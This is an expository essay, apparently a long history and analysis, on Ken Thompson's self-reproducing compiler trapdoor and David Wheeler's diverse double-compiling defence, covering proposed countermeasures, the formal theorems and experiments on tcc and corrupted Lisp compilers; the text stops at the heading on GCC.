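4. An attacker could do the same with any other program that handles programs. Thompson's examples are an assembler, a loader (which puts an executable into memory so that it can run) and microcode (the low-level instructions inside a processor that carry out each machine instruction). The lower the level, the harder the alteration is to detect.
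5. Therefore, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

Nobody disputes the first step, because compilers often mistranslate programs by accident and Thompson's 1975 compiler did so on purpose. The other steps need more care.

### Whether the trapdoor survives new versions

Thompson told his audience that the altered executable would reinsert the alteration whenever it compiled the clean source. But if programmers later change that source, the trigger may no longer match it, a weakness that Wheeler calls "fragility".

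The known examples are fragile. Thompson's program looked for three exact lines of `cc`. Wolfgang Goerigk, a computer scientist at Kiel, later built a corrupted Lisp compiler that compared the whole program it was compiling with a stored copy of the compiler's source, so almost any change to that source would end the attack. But both men were demonstrating the idea on source code they knew, and neither needed the trapdoor to last.

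To last, a trapdoor would only have to recognise the next version of the compiler each time, and it could do so from any passage the programmers had left unchanged. McDermott (1988), in *A Technique for Removing an Important Class of Trojan Horses*, a paper from the US Naval Research Laboratory, points out that even if someone scrambled every name in the source, the trigger could still look for other clues, such as comments, a string like "C Compiler, Version 3.7", or the number of error messages. Because the attacker knows which compiler to look for, the trigger doesn't have to decide whether an arbitrary text is a compiler, which no program can do in general.

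Wheeler's reply to the fragility objection is that an attacker can use many narrow triggers. Suppose, for illustration, that each release has a 5% chance of changing the passage that a given trigger matches. A single trigger then survives 20 releases with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the attacker plants five independent triggers, and any one of them can copy the whole alteration, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − (1 − 0.36)⁵, or about 89%.

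Real triggers would not be independent, since a complete rewrite of the compiler could remove all five passages at once. Each extra trigger could also misfire and expose the attack. But Wheeler points out that an attacker who already has a backdoor into the developers' machines can return and install new triggers. So "every later version" is too strong, but a trapdoor could plausibly last through years of ordinary maintenance.

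### Whether the conclusion follows

If the trapdoor survives, reading the source will not reveal it. Thompson had said in the lecture that even the most casual reading of the compiler's source would raise suspicions if the backdoor were still in it. McDermott thought this was too optimistic, because making sure a compiler's source is trustworthy is itself hard, and vendors seldom let outsiders see the source.

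Thompson gave no argument for his claim that alterations at lower levels are harder to detect, but it is plausible, because few people can read microcode and few tools exist to help them. However, an attacker who moves to a lower level loses some of the compiler's help. McDermott explains that a compiler trapdoor relies on the compiler to translate the malicious code for the target machine and place it in the middle of the executable, where it is hard to find. Microcode handles single instructions, so a trigger there would have to recognise the login program from a stream of them. An assembler may be a better compromise. Wheeler notes that GCC writes its output as assembly-language text and passes it to an assembler, which could look for familiar passages much as Thompson's program did.

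Thompson's conclusion depends on the word "totally". Someone who writes a login program from scratch and compiles it with his compiler may still get the backdoor. To avoid that risk, the programmer would also have to write the compiler, the assembler, the loader and the microcode, and probably design the processor. Hardly anyone has used code that meets this standard.

The argument also depends on a premise that Thompson never defended, that reading source code is the only way to check an executable. He said that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" would protect users from untrusted code, and McDermott accepted this only for cases where people have no other means of assurance. Members of PWB had such a means in 1975, when they found the extra function by listing the names in the executable. The lecture shows that source review alone is not enough.

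Wheeler reached a similar view with a different argument. He thought the problem was the lack of a practical way to verify independently that an executable corresponds to its source, rather than trust itself, since everyone has to trust other people for food and shelter as well as software. When Gadi Evron suggested in a 2009 exchange that the chain of trust must end in blind faith somewhere, Wheeler answered that one could reasonably widen the meaning of "compiler" to include other components. That makes the unchecked part smaller but seems unlikely to remove it.

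Many people nevertheless took the lecture to show that no defence was possible. Schneier wrote in 2006 that "everyone knows that there's no defense", and Wheeler recalls that the attack had almost become an axiom of computer security.

Thompson's answer was partly about people. The subtitle of the published lecture suggests that it may be more important to trust those who wrote the software, and his last paragraphs were about the young "hackers" then in the news. He objected that the press was making heroes of vandals, and he thought that only gaps in the criminal law saved them from serious prosecution. He argued that breaking into a computer should carry the same stigma as breaking into a neighbour's house, even if the door is unlocked.

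He did not explicitly connect these remarks to the compiler, but they fit the argument. Users who cannot check code have to rely on the character of the people who write it and on the threat of punishment. Punishment is a weak deterrent here because somebody has to discover the trapdoor first, and the longer it stays hidden, the harder it is to work out who planted it.

### Why the simple answers fail

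One obvious response is to read the executable and compare it with the source code. Henry Spencer wrote in a 1998 mailing-list post, *Re: LWN - The Trojan Horse*, that people had verified executables by hand for small and especially critical aerospace applications, but that this was impractical in general. A program could do the comparison instead, but it would have to follow all the rearrangements that a modern compiler makes to speed up code. Wheeler expects such a program to be about as complex as a compiler, and somebody would have to update it as the compiler changed.

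Robert Dewar, a developer of the Ada compiler GNAT, was less worried. In a newsgroup post, *Re: Compiling gnat into gcc-2.8.0*, Dewar (1998) answered a user who feared a Thompson-style trapdoor by recommending `objdump`, a tool that can show the generated instructions next to the source. This makes the instructions easier to read, but there are still a lot of them, and the reader has to trust `objdump`, which is itself compiled. Dewar also suggested rebuilding GNAT's whole history from version 1.00. That would bypass a trapdoor in a recent GNAT executable, but version 1.00 was built with another company's compiler, Alsys Ada, which the user would then have to trust.

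The most rigorous version of reading the executable came from Verifix, a German research project on provably correct compilers. *Will Informatics be able to Justify the Construction* (Goerigk and Langmaack, 2001) describes how the project translated a compiler through a series of intermediate languages, each very close to the next, so that people could check the output of every step against its input. Goerigk and Langmaack insisted that people do some of this checking, because a program that did all of it would itself need checking. Trust in the executable of the resulting first compiler therefore depends on human inspection and working hardware. Wheeler objects to the amount of labour this would take for an industrial compiler that optimises heavily.

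Writing everything in an interpreted language doesn't solve the problem either. An interpreter runs source code directly, without first producing an executable. But the interpreter itself has to run on the processor, so somebody has compiled it or written it in machine code, and the attacker can alter the interpreter instead.

Customers could also insist on receiving only source code and compile everything themselves, which helps a good deal for ordinary programs. Spencer suggested that several sites could compile the same program separately and compare checksums, short numbers computed from a file that almost certainly differ if the files differ. But if all the sites use the same corrupted compiler, they will produce the same corrupted program and the checksums will match. Wheeler adds that an attacker could put the trapdoor in the compiler's source for one release and remove it in the next.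 A customer who compiled the first release without reading it carefully would have a corrupted compiler from then on, even though the current source would be clean.

### Why a corrupted compiler passes the bootstrap test

The developers' routine check described earlier is known as the compiler bootstrap test. An existing compiler b compiles the new compiler's source s into the executable m₀ = c(s, b). Then m₀ compiles s into m₁ = c(s, m₀), and m₁ compiles s into m₂ = c(s, m₁). The test compares m₁ with m₂. Goerigk's *On Trojan Horses in Compiler Implementations* (1999) credits the test to a 1986 book by the language designer Niklaus Wirth and states it as a theorem, which Wheeler reproduces.

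The theorem says that m₁ = m₂, bit for bit, if all of these conditions hold:

- b, s and m₀ are correct.
- s and m₀ are deterministic, which means that the same input always gives the same output.
- Every compilation finishes.
- The hardware works properly.

The files m₀ and m₁ may contain quite different instructions, because different compilers produced them. But both behave as s specifies, so both must produce the same output when they compile s. The output of m₀ is m₁ and the output of m₁ is m₂, so m₁ and m₂ must be identical.

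The theorem implies that at least one of the conditions is false if m₁ and m₂ differ, so the developers have a fault to look for. But the conditions may also be false when m₁ and m₂ match. For instance, a compiler could mistranslate division of decimal fractions and still pass the test because its own source never divides any. A stable trapdoor in b also passes, because all three executables inherit it.

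A match shows that m₁ is a fixed point, a compiler x for which c(s, x) = x. In a newsgroup post, *Re: Compiler bootstrapping*, Worley (1993) used Thompson's compiler to point out that the same source can have more than one fixed point. Cox's run on Sixth Edition Unix is an example. The compiler built from the same clean source of `cc` settled at a larger size when he started from the altered compiler than when he started from the clean one. The bootstrap test follows a single chain of compilers, so it cannot show whether another starting point would have led to a different fixed point.

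GCC's developers had a build routine that came close to detecting a compiler trapdoor. Joe Buck (2009), in *Ken Thompson's Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a comment on a Linux news site, explained that the routine compiles GCC with an existing C compiler, which may be an older GCC or an unrelated one, then compiles GCC twice more and compares the last two results. If the first compiler is unrelated to GCC and clean, this should produce a GCC free of any trapdoor hidden in earlier GCC executables. But the routine compares the new GCC only with itself, so it would not reveal that the old one was corrupted.

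Goerigk (2000), in *Compiler Verification Revisited*, showed that a formal proof about the source does not rule out a trapdoor either. Using ACL2, a system for proving theorems about programs, he built a corrupted compiler that would pass the bootstrap test, the usual validation tests and any inspection or proof of its source code. He found it "surprisingly easy" to construct.

Wheeler later ran the example. The correct and corrupted compilers produced identical code for a program that computes factorials. When they compiled a dummy login program that only returned the words "this is the correct login", the corrupted compiler changed "correct" to "incorrect". The corrupted compiler copies itself in a similar way to Thompson's. Its stored text uses the number 2000 to mark where a copy of the text belongs, and the code that searches for this number writes it as 1999 + 1 so that the search does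 not replace its own instructions. Thompson had avoided a second percent sign for the same reason.

### Hiding the compiler from its trapdoor

The first published defence was a letter by Steve Draper in November 1984, in the magazine that had printed the lecture three months earlier. As Wheeler summarises it, Draper proposed writing a "paraphrase" of the compiler, which does the same job with different code and perhaps a few dummy statements. Let S be the clean source, S′ the paraphrase and A the suspect compiler. The defender first compiles S′ with A to get P = c(S′, A). If the trigger in A does not recognise S′ as the compiler, P has no trapdoor. The defender then compiles S with P to get Q = c(S, P), a clean compiler built from the original source.

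McDermott developed this idea in 1988. The temporary compiler need not be a full paraphrase. It could leave out most features, as long as it could compile the real compiler, and it could include large amounts of code that had nothing to do with compiling. McDermott also worked through what an attacker might do in response:

- The trigger could look for signs of what a program does. Many programmers generate parts of their compilers with standard tools, for example, and the output of those tools has regular patterns. The defender should then write the temporary compiler by hand and split it into very small files, so that the trigger never sees enough at once.
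- The attacker could make the trapdoor do some of the compiler's legitimate work, such as supporting programs while they run. Removing the trapdoor would then break the language, so the defender has to rebuild those supporting parts in the same way. McDermott credits this attack to Draper's letter.
- The attacker could add an ordinary virus to some other program, and have the virus and the compiler trapdoor restore each other. McDermott considered this the most effective response. The defender would have to keep all the source files in disguise all the time.

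McDermott claimed only that the defence makes the attacker's task more complicated and the trapdoor larger, and so probably easier to find. That claim is reasonable, but the defence gives the defender no evidence. If the trigger fires despite the disguise, P and Q both contain the trapdoor, and the defender does not find out. If the disguise works, the defender has a clean compiler but still does not know whether A was ever corrupted. Every other user of A would have to repeat the process or trust the defender's copy.

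Neither Draper nor McDermott mentioned a comparison that would have supplied the missing evidence. Suppose that S is deterministic and that A is said to be the result of compiling S with itself. If A is clean, then P, as a faithful paraphrase, should translate S exactly as A does, so Q should equal A bit for bit. With one of McDermott's reduced compilers in place of P, Q might contain different instructions, but it would still behave as S specifies, so compiling S again with Q, written c(S, Q), should produce A.

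### Comparing two chains of compilers

In a 1997 report, Goerigk and two colleagues briefly mentioned comparing results from different implementations. Wheeler quotes them as writing that an equal result from an "independent (whatever that is)" implementation "might perhaps increase confidence". They did not develop the idea, because they wanted a guarantee of correctness and were pursuing formal proofs.

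Spencer described a working procedure in his post of 23 November 1998. One cannot simply compile S with an unrelated compiler T and compare the result with A, because different compilers choose different instructions for the same source. Spencer's solution was to compile twice:

A₁ = c(S, A) and T₁ = c(S, T)

A₂ = c(S, A₁) and T₂ = c(S, T₁)

In Spencer's analogy, A₁ and T₁ are like two machines built from the same blueprints by different manufacturers and painted different colours. Comparing A₁ and T₁ directly isn't useful, but they should do the same work, so their outputs, A₂ and T₂, should be identical. Any difference points to a serious bug or to an infection in one of the original compilers. T should have origins as different from A's as possible, but it can be slow, produce poor code or even be an interpreter, since it will be used only for this test.

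This test differs from the bootstrap test because it starts from two compilers. If A has a stable trapdoor and T is clean, the two chains settle at different fixed points, and comparing them reveals the difference. To avoid detection, an attacker would also have to corrupt T so that it had the same effect on S as A does.

Spencer's post, a few paragraphs on a mailing list, has gaps. It does not mention that the compiler must be deterministic, although even a clean compiler would fail the test if it wrote the date into its output. It also compares A₂ with T₂ and leaves out A, the file that people are actually using. Suppose that A has a trigger for the login program but none for the compiler. Then A₁ is clean and A₂ matches T₂, so the defender wrongly concludes that A is clean, while A still inserts a backdoor when it compiles the login program. Comparing T₂ with A directly would catch this.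 Spencer did not pursue his idea and, according to Wheeler, eventually forgot about it.

Others described nearly the same procedure in the next few years. Wheeler credits Lawrence Lee with describing most of it in a mailing-list post in June 2000, but Lee implied that the final results might not be identical. In 2003, Lukasz Luzar explained how to rebuild a system from scratch with a different trusted compiler, but he did not say that the result should match the original exactly.

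That omission matters a great deal in practice. If the two files may differ, the defender has to decide whether the differences are harmless, and no program can decide in general whether two executables behave the same way. If the files must be identical, a very simple program can compare them. Outsiders can also run the check on a compiler in use, and each can choose a different T, so an attacker would have to corrupt all of those compilers as well as the original. Wheeler found no public demonstration of the method, by Spencer or anyone else, before starting work on it.

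## How diverse double-compiling works and what has been proved about it, 2005–2009

Wheeler turned Spencer's idea of comparing two chains of compilers into a full procedure and named it diverse double-compiling, or DDC. He first published it in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a December 2005 conference paper that covers only compilers built by a compiler with the same source code. His 2009 dissertation removes this restriction, states the assumptions formally and proves three theorems.

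### The procedure

DDC involves three executables and two pieces of source code:

- **cA** is the compiler under test, the executable that somebody wants to check.
- **sA** is the source code that cA supposedly comes from.
- **cP** is the parent, the compiler that supposedly built cA.
- **sP** is the parent's supposed source code, often an older version of sA.
- **cT** is the trusted compiler, an unrelated compiler that can compile sP.

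If the supplier's account of cA is true, then cA = c(sA, cP), where c(s, b) again means the result of compiling source s with compiler b. The defender rebuilds cA in two steps, starting from cT:

stage1 = c(sP, cT)

stage2 = c(sA, stage1)

The defender then compares stage2 with cA bit for bit. If they are identical and some assumptions hold, cA corresponds to sA. Neither compilation runs cA or cP, so a trapdoor in either cannot affect stage2.

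Wheeler recommends doing a regeneration check before DDC. The defender compiles sA with cP, repeating the process that supposedly produced cA, and checks whether the result is cA. If it is not, the defender has overlooked something that affects the output, such as a compiler option or the version of a library, and DDC would fail for the same reason. Wheeler found that the check often fails because many organisations do not record everything they would need to rebuild their own executables. Like passing the bootstrap test, passing this check does not show that cA is free of a trapdoor.

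In a common special case, sP and sA are the same source, s. Developers often compile a new version of a compiler with itself before releasing it, so that the compiler benefits from its own latest optimisations. In this case, the test is whether c(s, c(s, cT)) = cA, and the regeneration check can be as simple as c(s, cA) = cA.

The check also catches a cA with a trigger for the login program but none for the compiler, which Spencer's version would have missed.

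The general form is still needed for many compilers. The parent may be an older release, or the same release with different options. Wheeler also imagines a Java compiler written in C and a C compiler written in Java, each needed to build the other.

### Why unrelated compilers lead to the same file

Many people new to DDC mistakenly think it requires two different compilers to produce identical executables, which practically never happens with a program as large as a compiler. When Schneier described the method on his blog in January 2006, several readers objected on these grounds. One pointed out that two compilers may keep the same value in different registers, the small storage slots inside a processor, but withdrew the objection eleven minutes later after seeing another reader's explanation. An error in the 2005 paper may have added to the confusion. One sentence lists c(sA, cT) among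 the files that should be identical, but Wheeler later noted on his page that it should have said c(sA, cA).

DDC compares what stage1 and cP produce when they compile sA. It does not compare stage1 with cP, which will differ, as the readers said.

Wheeler explains this with a C program that prints the result of 2 + 2. Two working C compilers will almost certainly turn it into different executables, but both executables will print 4. The same applies to sP, a program whose output is an executable. Stage1 and cP are two translations of sP, so if both are accurate, they must give the same output for the same input. Given sA, they produce stage2 and cA respectively. The registers that cA uses depend on the rules written in sP, not on the compiler that translated sP.

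The two compilers can target different processors. In the 2005 paper's example, the source is for a compiler that generates x86 code, while the trusted compiler generates code for the Motorola 68000 family. Stage1 then runs only on a 68000-type machine, but it still generates x86 code because it was compiled from that source. Stage2 is therefore an x86 executable and can be identical to cA.

The argument has a limit, because a language does not define what every program must do with every input. If a C program reads a number into an `int` and adds one, every correct compiler must produce an executable that turns 5 into 6. But the C standard guarantees only 16 bits for an `int`, so two correctly compiled copies may give different answers when the input is 2,147,483,648. DDC, however, needs stage1 and cP to agree on only one input, the source sA.

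### A worked example

Let s be the clean source shared by a compiler and its parent, so sP = sA = s, and let t be the extra code of a self-reproducing trapdoor. Each executable in this example is a translation of either s or s + t, and its instructions are in one of two styles. Style A is the kind of code that s specifies, and style T is the kind that cT generates.

| Case | cA | stage1 = c(s, cT) | stage2 = c(s, stage1) | stage2 and cA |
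|---|---|---|---|---|
| cA and cT are both clean | s in style A | s in style T | s in style A | Match |
| cA is altered, cT is clean | s + t in style A | s in style T | s in style A | Mismatch |
| cA and cT are altered in the same way | s + t in style A | s + t in style T | s + t in style A | False match |

In the middle row, cA would pass the regeneration check because it adds t whenever it compiles s. DDC exposes cA because stage1 comes from a compiler that does not add t.

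In the last row, cT recognises s and adds t to it. Stage1 therefore contains the trapdoor and adds t again in the next step, so stage2 matches the altered cA exactly. This match requires cT to add the same trapdoor as cA. If cT added a different trapdoor, u, stage2 would be a translation of s + u and would not match.

The table leaves out the case where cA is clean and cT is altered. Stage2 would then contain t but cA would not, so the defender would see a mismatch even though the compiler under test is clean.

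Diverse double-compiling would also detect a trapdoor that copies itself only occasionally, because the result depends on whether this particular cA contains the trapdoor, however unpredictably its ancestors behaved.

### The assumptions

Wheeler uses "trusted" in a narrow sense, meaning that the defender has good reason to believe that cT contains no triggers and payloads that would affect the result of DDC. The defender must have the same confidence in the machine and operating system, the program that compares the files, and the process used to obtain cA, sA and sP. A compiler with many trapdoors could still serve as cT if they were aimed only at other programs.

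The trusted compiler could also have bugs, as long as they do not affect the compilation of sP. Requiring a bug-free compiler would leave defenders with few to choose from. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) spent three years testing compilers on randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 new bugs. Every compiler they tested silently generated wrong code for some valid program.

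The trusted compiler, cT, must also handle every language feature that sP uses, including unofficial extensions, but it can ignore the rest. If cT cannot handle some construct, the defender can first rewrite that part of sP, by hand or with a program. The rewriting then counts as part of cT and needs the same trust.

Finally, the compiler that sP describes must be deterministic when it compiles sA. Some compilers choose at random between equally good translations, though GCC lets the user set the random seed. Some Java compilers have ordered parts of their output by values calculated from memory addresses, which may change from run to run. The output can also vary if threads finish in a different order or the compiler stores the date in it.

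The trusted compiler need not be deterministic. If it makes random choices, stage1 may be a different file each time, but every version will be an accurate translation of sP and will therefore produce the same stage2.

### The three theorems

Wheeler first wrote his proofs by hand, but he found them hard to check and harder to amend when he wanted to cover steps that run on different machines. He therefore restated the problem in first-order logic, a standard formal language for mathematical reasoning, and used Prover9, a program that searches for proofs. A separate program, Ivy, checked every step of Prover9's proofs. During this work, he discovered that he needed three theorems instead of the one he had planned.

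He defines an executable as exactly corresponding to its source if it does everything the source specifies and nothing else. His formal version of c(s, b) also includes the machine the compiler runs on, the machine it generates code for, and outside influences such as random numbers. The statements below leave these out.

**Theorem 1.** If stage2 = cA, then cA exactly corresponds to sA.

The proof needs five assumptions, two of which simply define stage1 and stage2. It runs as follows:

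1. By assumption, cT translates sP accurately.
2. Also by assumption, any accurate translation of sP is a compiler that translates sA accurately. Stage1 is such a translation, so it translates sA accurately.
3. When a compiler translates a source accurately, the result exactly corresponds to that source. Stage2 therefore corresponds to sA.
4. If cA is identical to stage2, then cA corresponds to sA as well.

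This proof uses neither cP nor determinism. If stage2 matches cA, it doesn't matter whether the supplier told the truth about how cA was built. Step 3 holds whether or not the files match, so a defender who finds a mismatch still has an accurate translation of sA in stage2, provided the assumptions are true.

The assumption in step 2 is easy to overlook. Suppose a mistake in sP causes any compiler built from sP to mistranslate a line in sA. Then cP and stage1 will both mistranslate that line, and cA and stage2 will match even though neither corresponds to sA.

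The theorem does not work in reverse, because cA can correspond to sA without matching stage2. This can happen if cA has unused bytes at the end or was produced by a different but honest compiler. A test for equivalent behaviour would avoid such false alarms, but no program can perform it in every case. If one could, two executables could each run it on the pair of them, then behave differently if it found them equivalent and identically if it did not, so the result would be wrong either way.

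**Theorem 2.** cA = stage2 if all of these conditions hold:

- cT translates sP accurately.
- cP exactly corresponds to sP.
- cA really is the result of compiling sA with cP.
- The compiler that sP describes is deterministic and portable when it compiles sA. ("Portable" means that it gives the same output on all the machines involved.)

As in the 2 + 2 argument, stage1 and cP both correspond to sP, so they produce the same output from sA. The formal proof has nine assumptions and 30 steps, mainly because Wheeler had to model details such as the different ways operating systems store text. Without this theorem, the first theorem could be true but useless, because compilers without trapdoors might never produce a match.

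**Theorem 3.** If a grandparent compiler cGP produced cP from sP, and cGP translates sP accurately, then cP exactly corresponds to sP.

This establishes the second condition of Theorem 2 in the usual case where an earlier compiler built the parent. If someone translated sP into machine code by hand, there is no cGP, and the defender needs another reason to accept the condition.

The proofs are short, and most of their content is in the assumptions. The computer checks make it very unlikely that Wheeler made a mistake in the logic, but they cannot show that the assumptions are true of a real compiler on a real machine. He used another program, Mace4, to confirm that each theorem's assumptions are consistent, since anything can be proved from contradictory ones. The main benefit of the formal work is probably the complete list of assumptions, because an attacker can get a corrupted compiler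 to pass only by making one of Theorem 1's assumptions false.

### What a mismatch shows

If stage2 and cA differ, at least one assumption of Theorem 2 is false, but the mismatch does not show which one. Somebody may have altered cA or cP. The mismatch could also come from a bug in cT that affects sP, a compiler that is not deterministic, or a supplier who published the wrong version of the source or left out an option. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate but does not by itself prove an attack. Even if cA is corrupted, the corruption may have been accidental.

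The defender can narrow down the causes by repeating DDC with other trusted compilers. If several unrelated compilers lead to the same stage2, and it still differs from cA, a fault in cT probably isn't the cause. The defender can also use the bytes that differ to decide where to start reading, which is far less work than reading a whole executable.

### Whether DDC only moves the trust to another compiler

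Schneier expected readers to see no progress in DDC, because testing for a trusted compiler requires another trusted compiler, and so on "all the way down". Wheeler admits that DDC does not remove this problem. A defender can use DDC to check cT, but only with yet another compiler. The series must either stop or return to a compiler already used, and the defender then needs some other reason for confidence.

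A formal proof of cT would be one. Wheeler expects that most defenders will find it easier to choose a cT that an attacker is unlikely to have corrupted in the same way:

- It should share no code with cA or cP, and ideally neither of them, in any version, should ever have compiled it. Otherwise an ancestor that they have in common could have infected both sides.
- It can be much older than cA, because an attacker could hardly have written a trigger for a compiler that did not exist yet. This helps only if the defender can verify that the old copy is genuine.
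- It can run on a different processor and operating system, in case the trapdoor is in the system around the compiler.
- The defender can disguise the source before compiling it, as Draper and McDermott suggested, so that a trigger in cT does not recognise it.

None of these gives certainty, but the defender now has to trust much less. Without DDC, one altered compiler is enough to mislead everyone who uses it, whereas a DDC match can miss a planted trapdoor only if both compilers are altered and the alterations agree. Schneier adds that the defender doesn't have to know in advance which compiler is sound. If cT is sound, a match clears cA, and if cA is sound, there is no trapdoor to miss.

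The defender also has an advantage in timing, because the attacker has to alter cA first. The defender can then choose cT, keep the choice secret, or even write a new compiler for the purpose.

Even a trustworthy cT would often be a poor tool for everyday use. It may be slow, produce slow programs, lack features, cost too much or generate code for the wrong processor. A small compiler with few optimisations is easier to verify, but the same simplicity makes it unsuitable for daily work. More importantly, people who used cT for everything would again depend on one executable, with no second compiler to reveal whether an attacker had altered it.

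Thompson's own objection was about cost. Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC)* (2009), the slides for his dissertation defence, reproduces an email in which Thompson called the 2005 paper very nice in theory. In practice, he wrote, "the cure is at least as bad as the disease". He made three points:

- He thought the threat was close to zero, because very few people can distribute an altered compiler widely. A criminal would find it easier to bribe someone at a company whose updates people install without a second thought. Wheeler replied that an intruder could gain the same position by breaking into the developers' machines, and that defenders already know how to detect the easier attacks.
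- The C compiler is only one target among many. Assemblers, linkers, libraries and other languages would each need the same treatment, and Thompson did not know how to find them all. Wheeler agreed that this would not be trivial, but thought that people could gradually extend DDC to a whole Linux distribution.
- Keeping the trusted versions up to date would be very hard. Wheeler answered that cT has to compile only one or a few programs and can be slow, so there is little to keep up.

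Wheeler's third reply is convincing if Thompson meant the trusted compilers. The second point is harder to dismiss, since a clean C compiler does not help much if the attacker has altered the linker. The theorems still hold, but this point affects how much work a defender must do before they apply to a whole system.

### Whether independent compilers share faults

Jeff Offutt, a member of Wheeler's dissertation committee, asked how DDC relates to N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system accepts the majority answer. This method is most effective if the versions fail independently, but a well-known experiment had shown that they may not.

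For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a Pascal program to decide from radar data whether a simplified anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests.

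If versions fail independently, their individual failure rates determine how often two or more should fail together. The chance of a joint failure is 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is the chance that no version fails on a given test and P₁ is the chance that exactly one does. For these programs, about 127 joint failures would be expected in the million tests, but there were 1,255. In a few tests, eight versions failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

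Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

Programs written by AI agents show the same pattern. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 69 versions, 48 of which passed the acceptance test. If the versions failed independently, a million tests would be expected to produce 6 joint failures for Pascal, 57 for Python and 6 for Rust, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on The Shape of Code. Each language actually had about 425. A defender who asked several AI agents to write trusted compilers should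 probably not assume that the compilers' bugs would be unrelated.

Wheeler gives two reasons why such results do not undermine DDC as a test for trapdoors. First, the students made similar mistakes because they were all trying to solve the same difficult problem. A self-reproducing trapdoor takes clever, deliberate programming, and someone writing an unrelated compiler is extremely unlikely to produce the same one by accident. Second, N-version programming has to work for every input it may receive, while DDC depends on what happens with one pair of inputs, sP and sA.

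If ordinary bugs happen to make cT and the compilers behind cA mistranslate the source in the same way, stage2 can match a cA that does not correspond to sA. Wheeler expects this to be rare in mature compilers, which have to pass large test suites and usually compile themselves as part of their testing.

Evidence from compiler testing gives him some support. John Regehr worked on the 2011 study of compiler bugs and on Csmith, the program that generated its tests. When a reader of *Who Fuzzes the Fuzzer?*, a post on Regehr's blog Embedded in Academia, asked whether the same bugs turned up in several compilers, the answer was "almost never". In another post, Regehr guessed that most of the students' difficulties came directly from the specification, so they tended to go wrong in similar ways. Most of the hard problems in a compiler involve preserving a program's meaning while transforming it.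 But he thought shared faults could well exist in tricky, little-used parts of C, such as the settings for rounding, which Csmith did not test.

### What a match leaves to the reader of the source

A match shows that cA does what sA specifies, but sA may specify something harmful. In 2016, programmers discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was by default quietly adding calls to the programs it compiled, so that they reported data about their use. Wheeler notes that DDC would not typically detect something like this. If the compiler's source contains the instructions to add such calls, a compiler built faithfully from that source will contain them too.

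The defender therefore has to read sA, and also sP if it is different. A defender who reads only sA could miss a trapdoor that an attacker put in one release's source and removed from the next. If sP is the infected release and sA the cleaned one, cT faithfully compiles the trapdoor from sP into stage1. Stage1 then passes it on to stage2, just as cP passed it on to cA, and stage2 matches cA. If sP is an older version of sA, the extra work may be modest, since a reviewer can read one in full and then only the differences.

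## Diverse double-compiling in practice, and how it can fail

Nobody seems to have publicly tried diverse double-compiling before 2005. On a GCC mailing list in 2004, one person knew of no effort to do it, and another replied, "I guess we all sorta hope someone else is doing it." Wheeler tested the method on a small C compiler for his 2005 paper, then on two Lisp compilers and GCC for his dissertation. He prepared each compiler himself, so the results are evidence about the method but not about the compilers people were using at the time.

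### The Tiny C Compiler

Wheeler tested diverse double-compiling on Fabrice Bellard's Tiny C Compiler, or tcc. He built version 0.9.20 with GCC 3.4.3, worked up to version 0.9.22 through a chain of recompilations, and treated the last executable as the suspect. He also used GCC 3.4.3 as the trusted compiler. If that copy of GCC had contained a trapdoor aimed at tcc, both the suspect and the executable built to check it could have inherited the trapdoor, so the test could only show whether the procedure worked.

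At first, stage2 did not match the suspect compiler, even though the suspect had passed the regeneration check. Wheeler had to do a lot of work to find the two causes, both of which were harmless.

One was a bug in how tcc handled negative numbers. An x86 instruction can store a constant between −128 and 127 in one byte instead of four. tcc's source tests whether a number fits by cutting it to its lowest 8 bits, expanding those back to 32 bits and checking that the number is unchanged. For example, −36 is `ffffffdc` in hexadecimal, and its lowest 8 bits are `dc`. A correct C compiler expands this by filling the upper 24 bits with ones (sign extension), which gives `ffffffdc` again, so −36 fits. When tcc 0.9.22 compiled this test, it left out the sign extension. The expanded number was then `000000dc`, so −36 wrongly failed the test.

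A tcc built by GCC therefore produced three-byte instructions where a tcc built by tcc produced six-byte instructions with the same effect. Wheeler tracked down the bug, then found that it was already on tcc's list of known defects. His theorems did not guarantee a match in this case, because the compiler that built the parent had not translated the parent's source accurately.

The other cause was uninitialised data. One type of decimal number takes up 10 bytes, but tcc stored it in 12 and never set the last two. When tcc wrote the constant 0.0 into an executable, those two bytes contained whatever was already in memory. The tcc built by GCC wrote eleven zero bytes followed by `c9`, and the tcc built by itself wrote twelve zero bytes. Programs ignore the extra bytes, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal the difference.

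Wheeler changed tcc's source to avoid both problems, and the files then matched exactly. To also cover the original release, he treated it as a later version of his patched one. He had already verified the patched compiler, so he only had to read the few lines that differed and use the patched compiler to compile the original.

### A compiler known to be malicious

A member of Wheeler's dissertation committee asked him to try the method on a malicious compiler. Wheeler used Goerigk's pair of Lisp compilers, one correct and one corrupted, which he adapted to Common Lisp. The trusted compiler was GNU CLISP. Both of Goerigk's compilers could regenerate themselves from the clean source, but stage2 matched only the correct one.

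Wheeler then ran a standard tool that lists the differences between two files. The additions in the corrupted executable began like this:

```
+ (DEFCODE LOGIN-SOURCE
+  ((PUSHC ((DEFUN LOGIN NIL '(THIS IS THE CORRECT LOGIN)))) (POP 0)))
```

The corrupted executable had about 270 more lines than the correct one, which had about 60. The extra lines included several copies of the compiler's own source and a function for replacing one piece of text with another. Near the end were instructions that compared each program with the stored login program and, if they matched, compiled a version containing the word INCORRECT. Wheeler saw at once that something was wrong, because a compiler should not check for the login program.

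This case was easy because Goerigk's compilers generate code for a simple imaginary machine, and that code keeps function names, so a person can read it. The differences in tcc were benign and only a few bytes of x86 code, but they took far longer to explain.

### GCC

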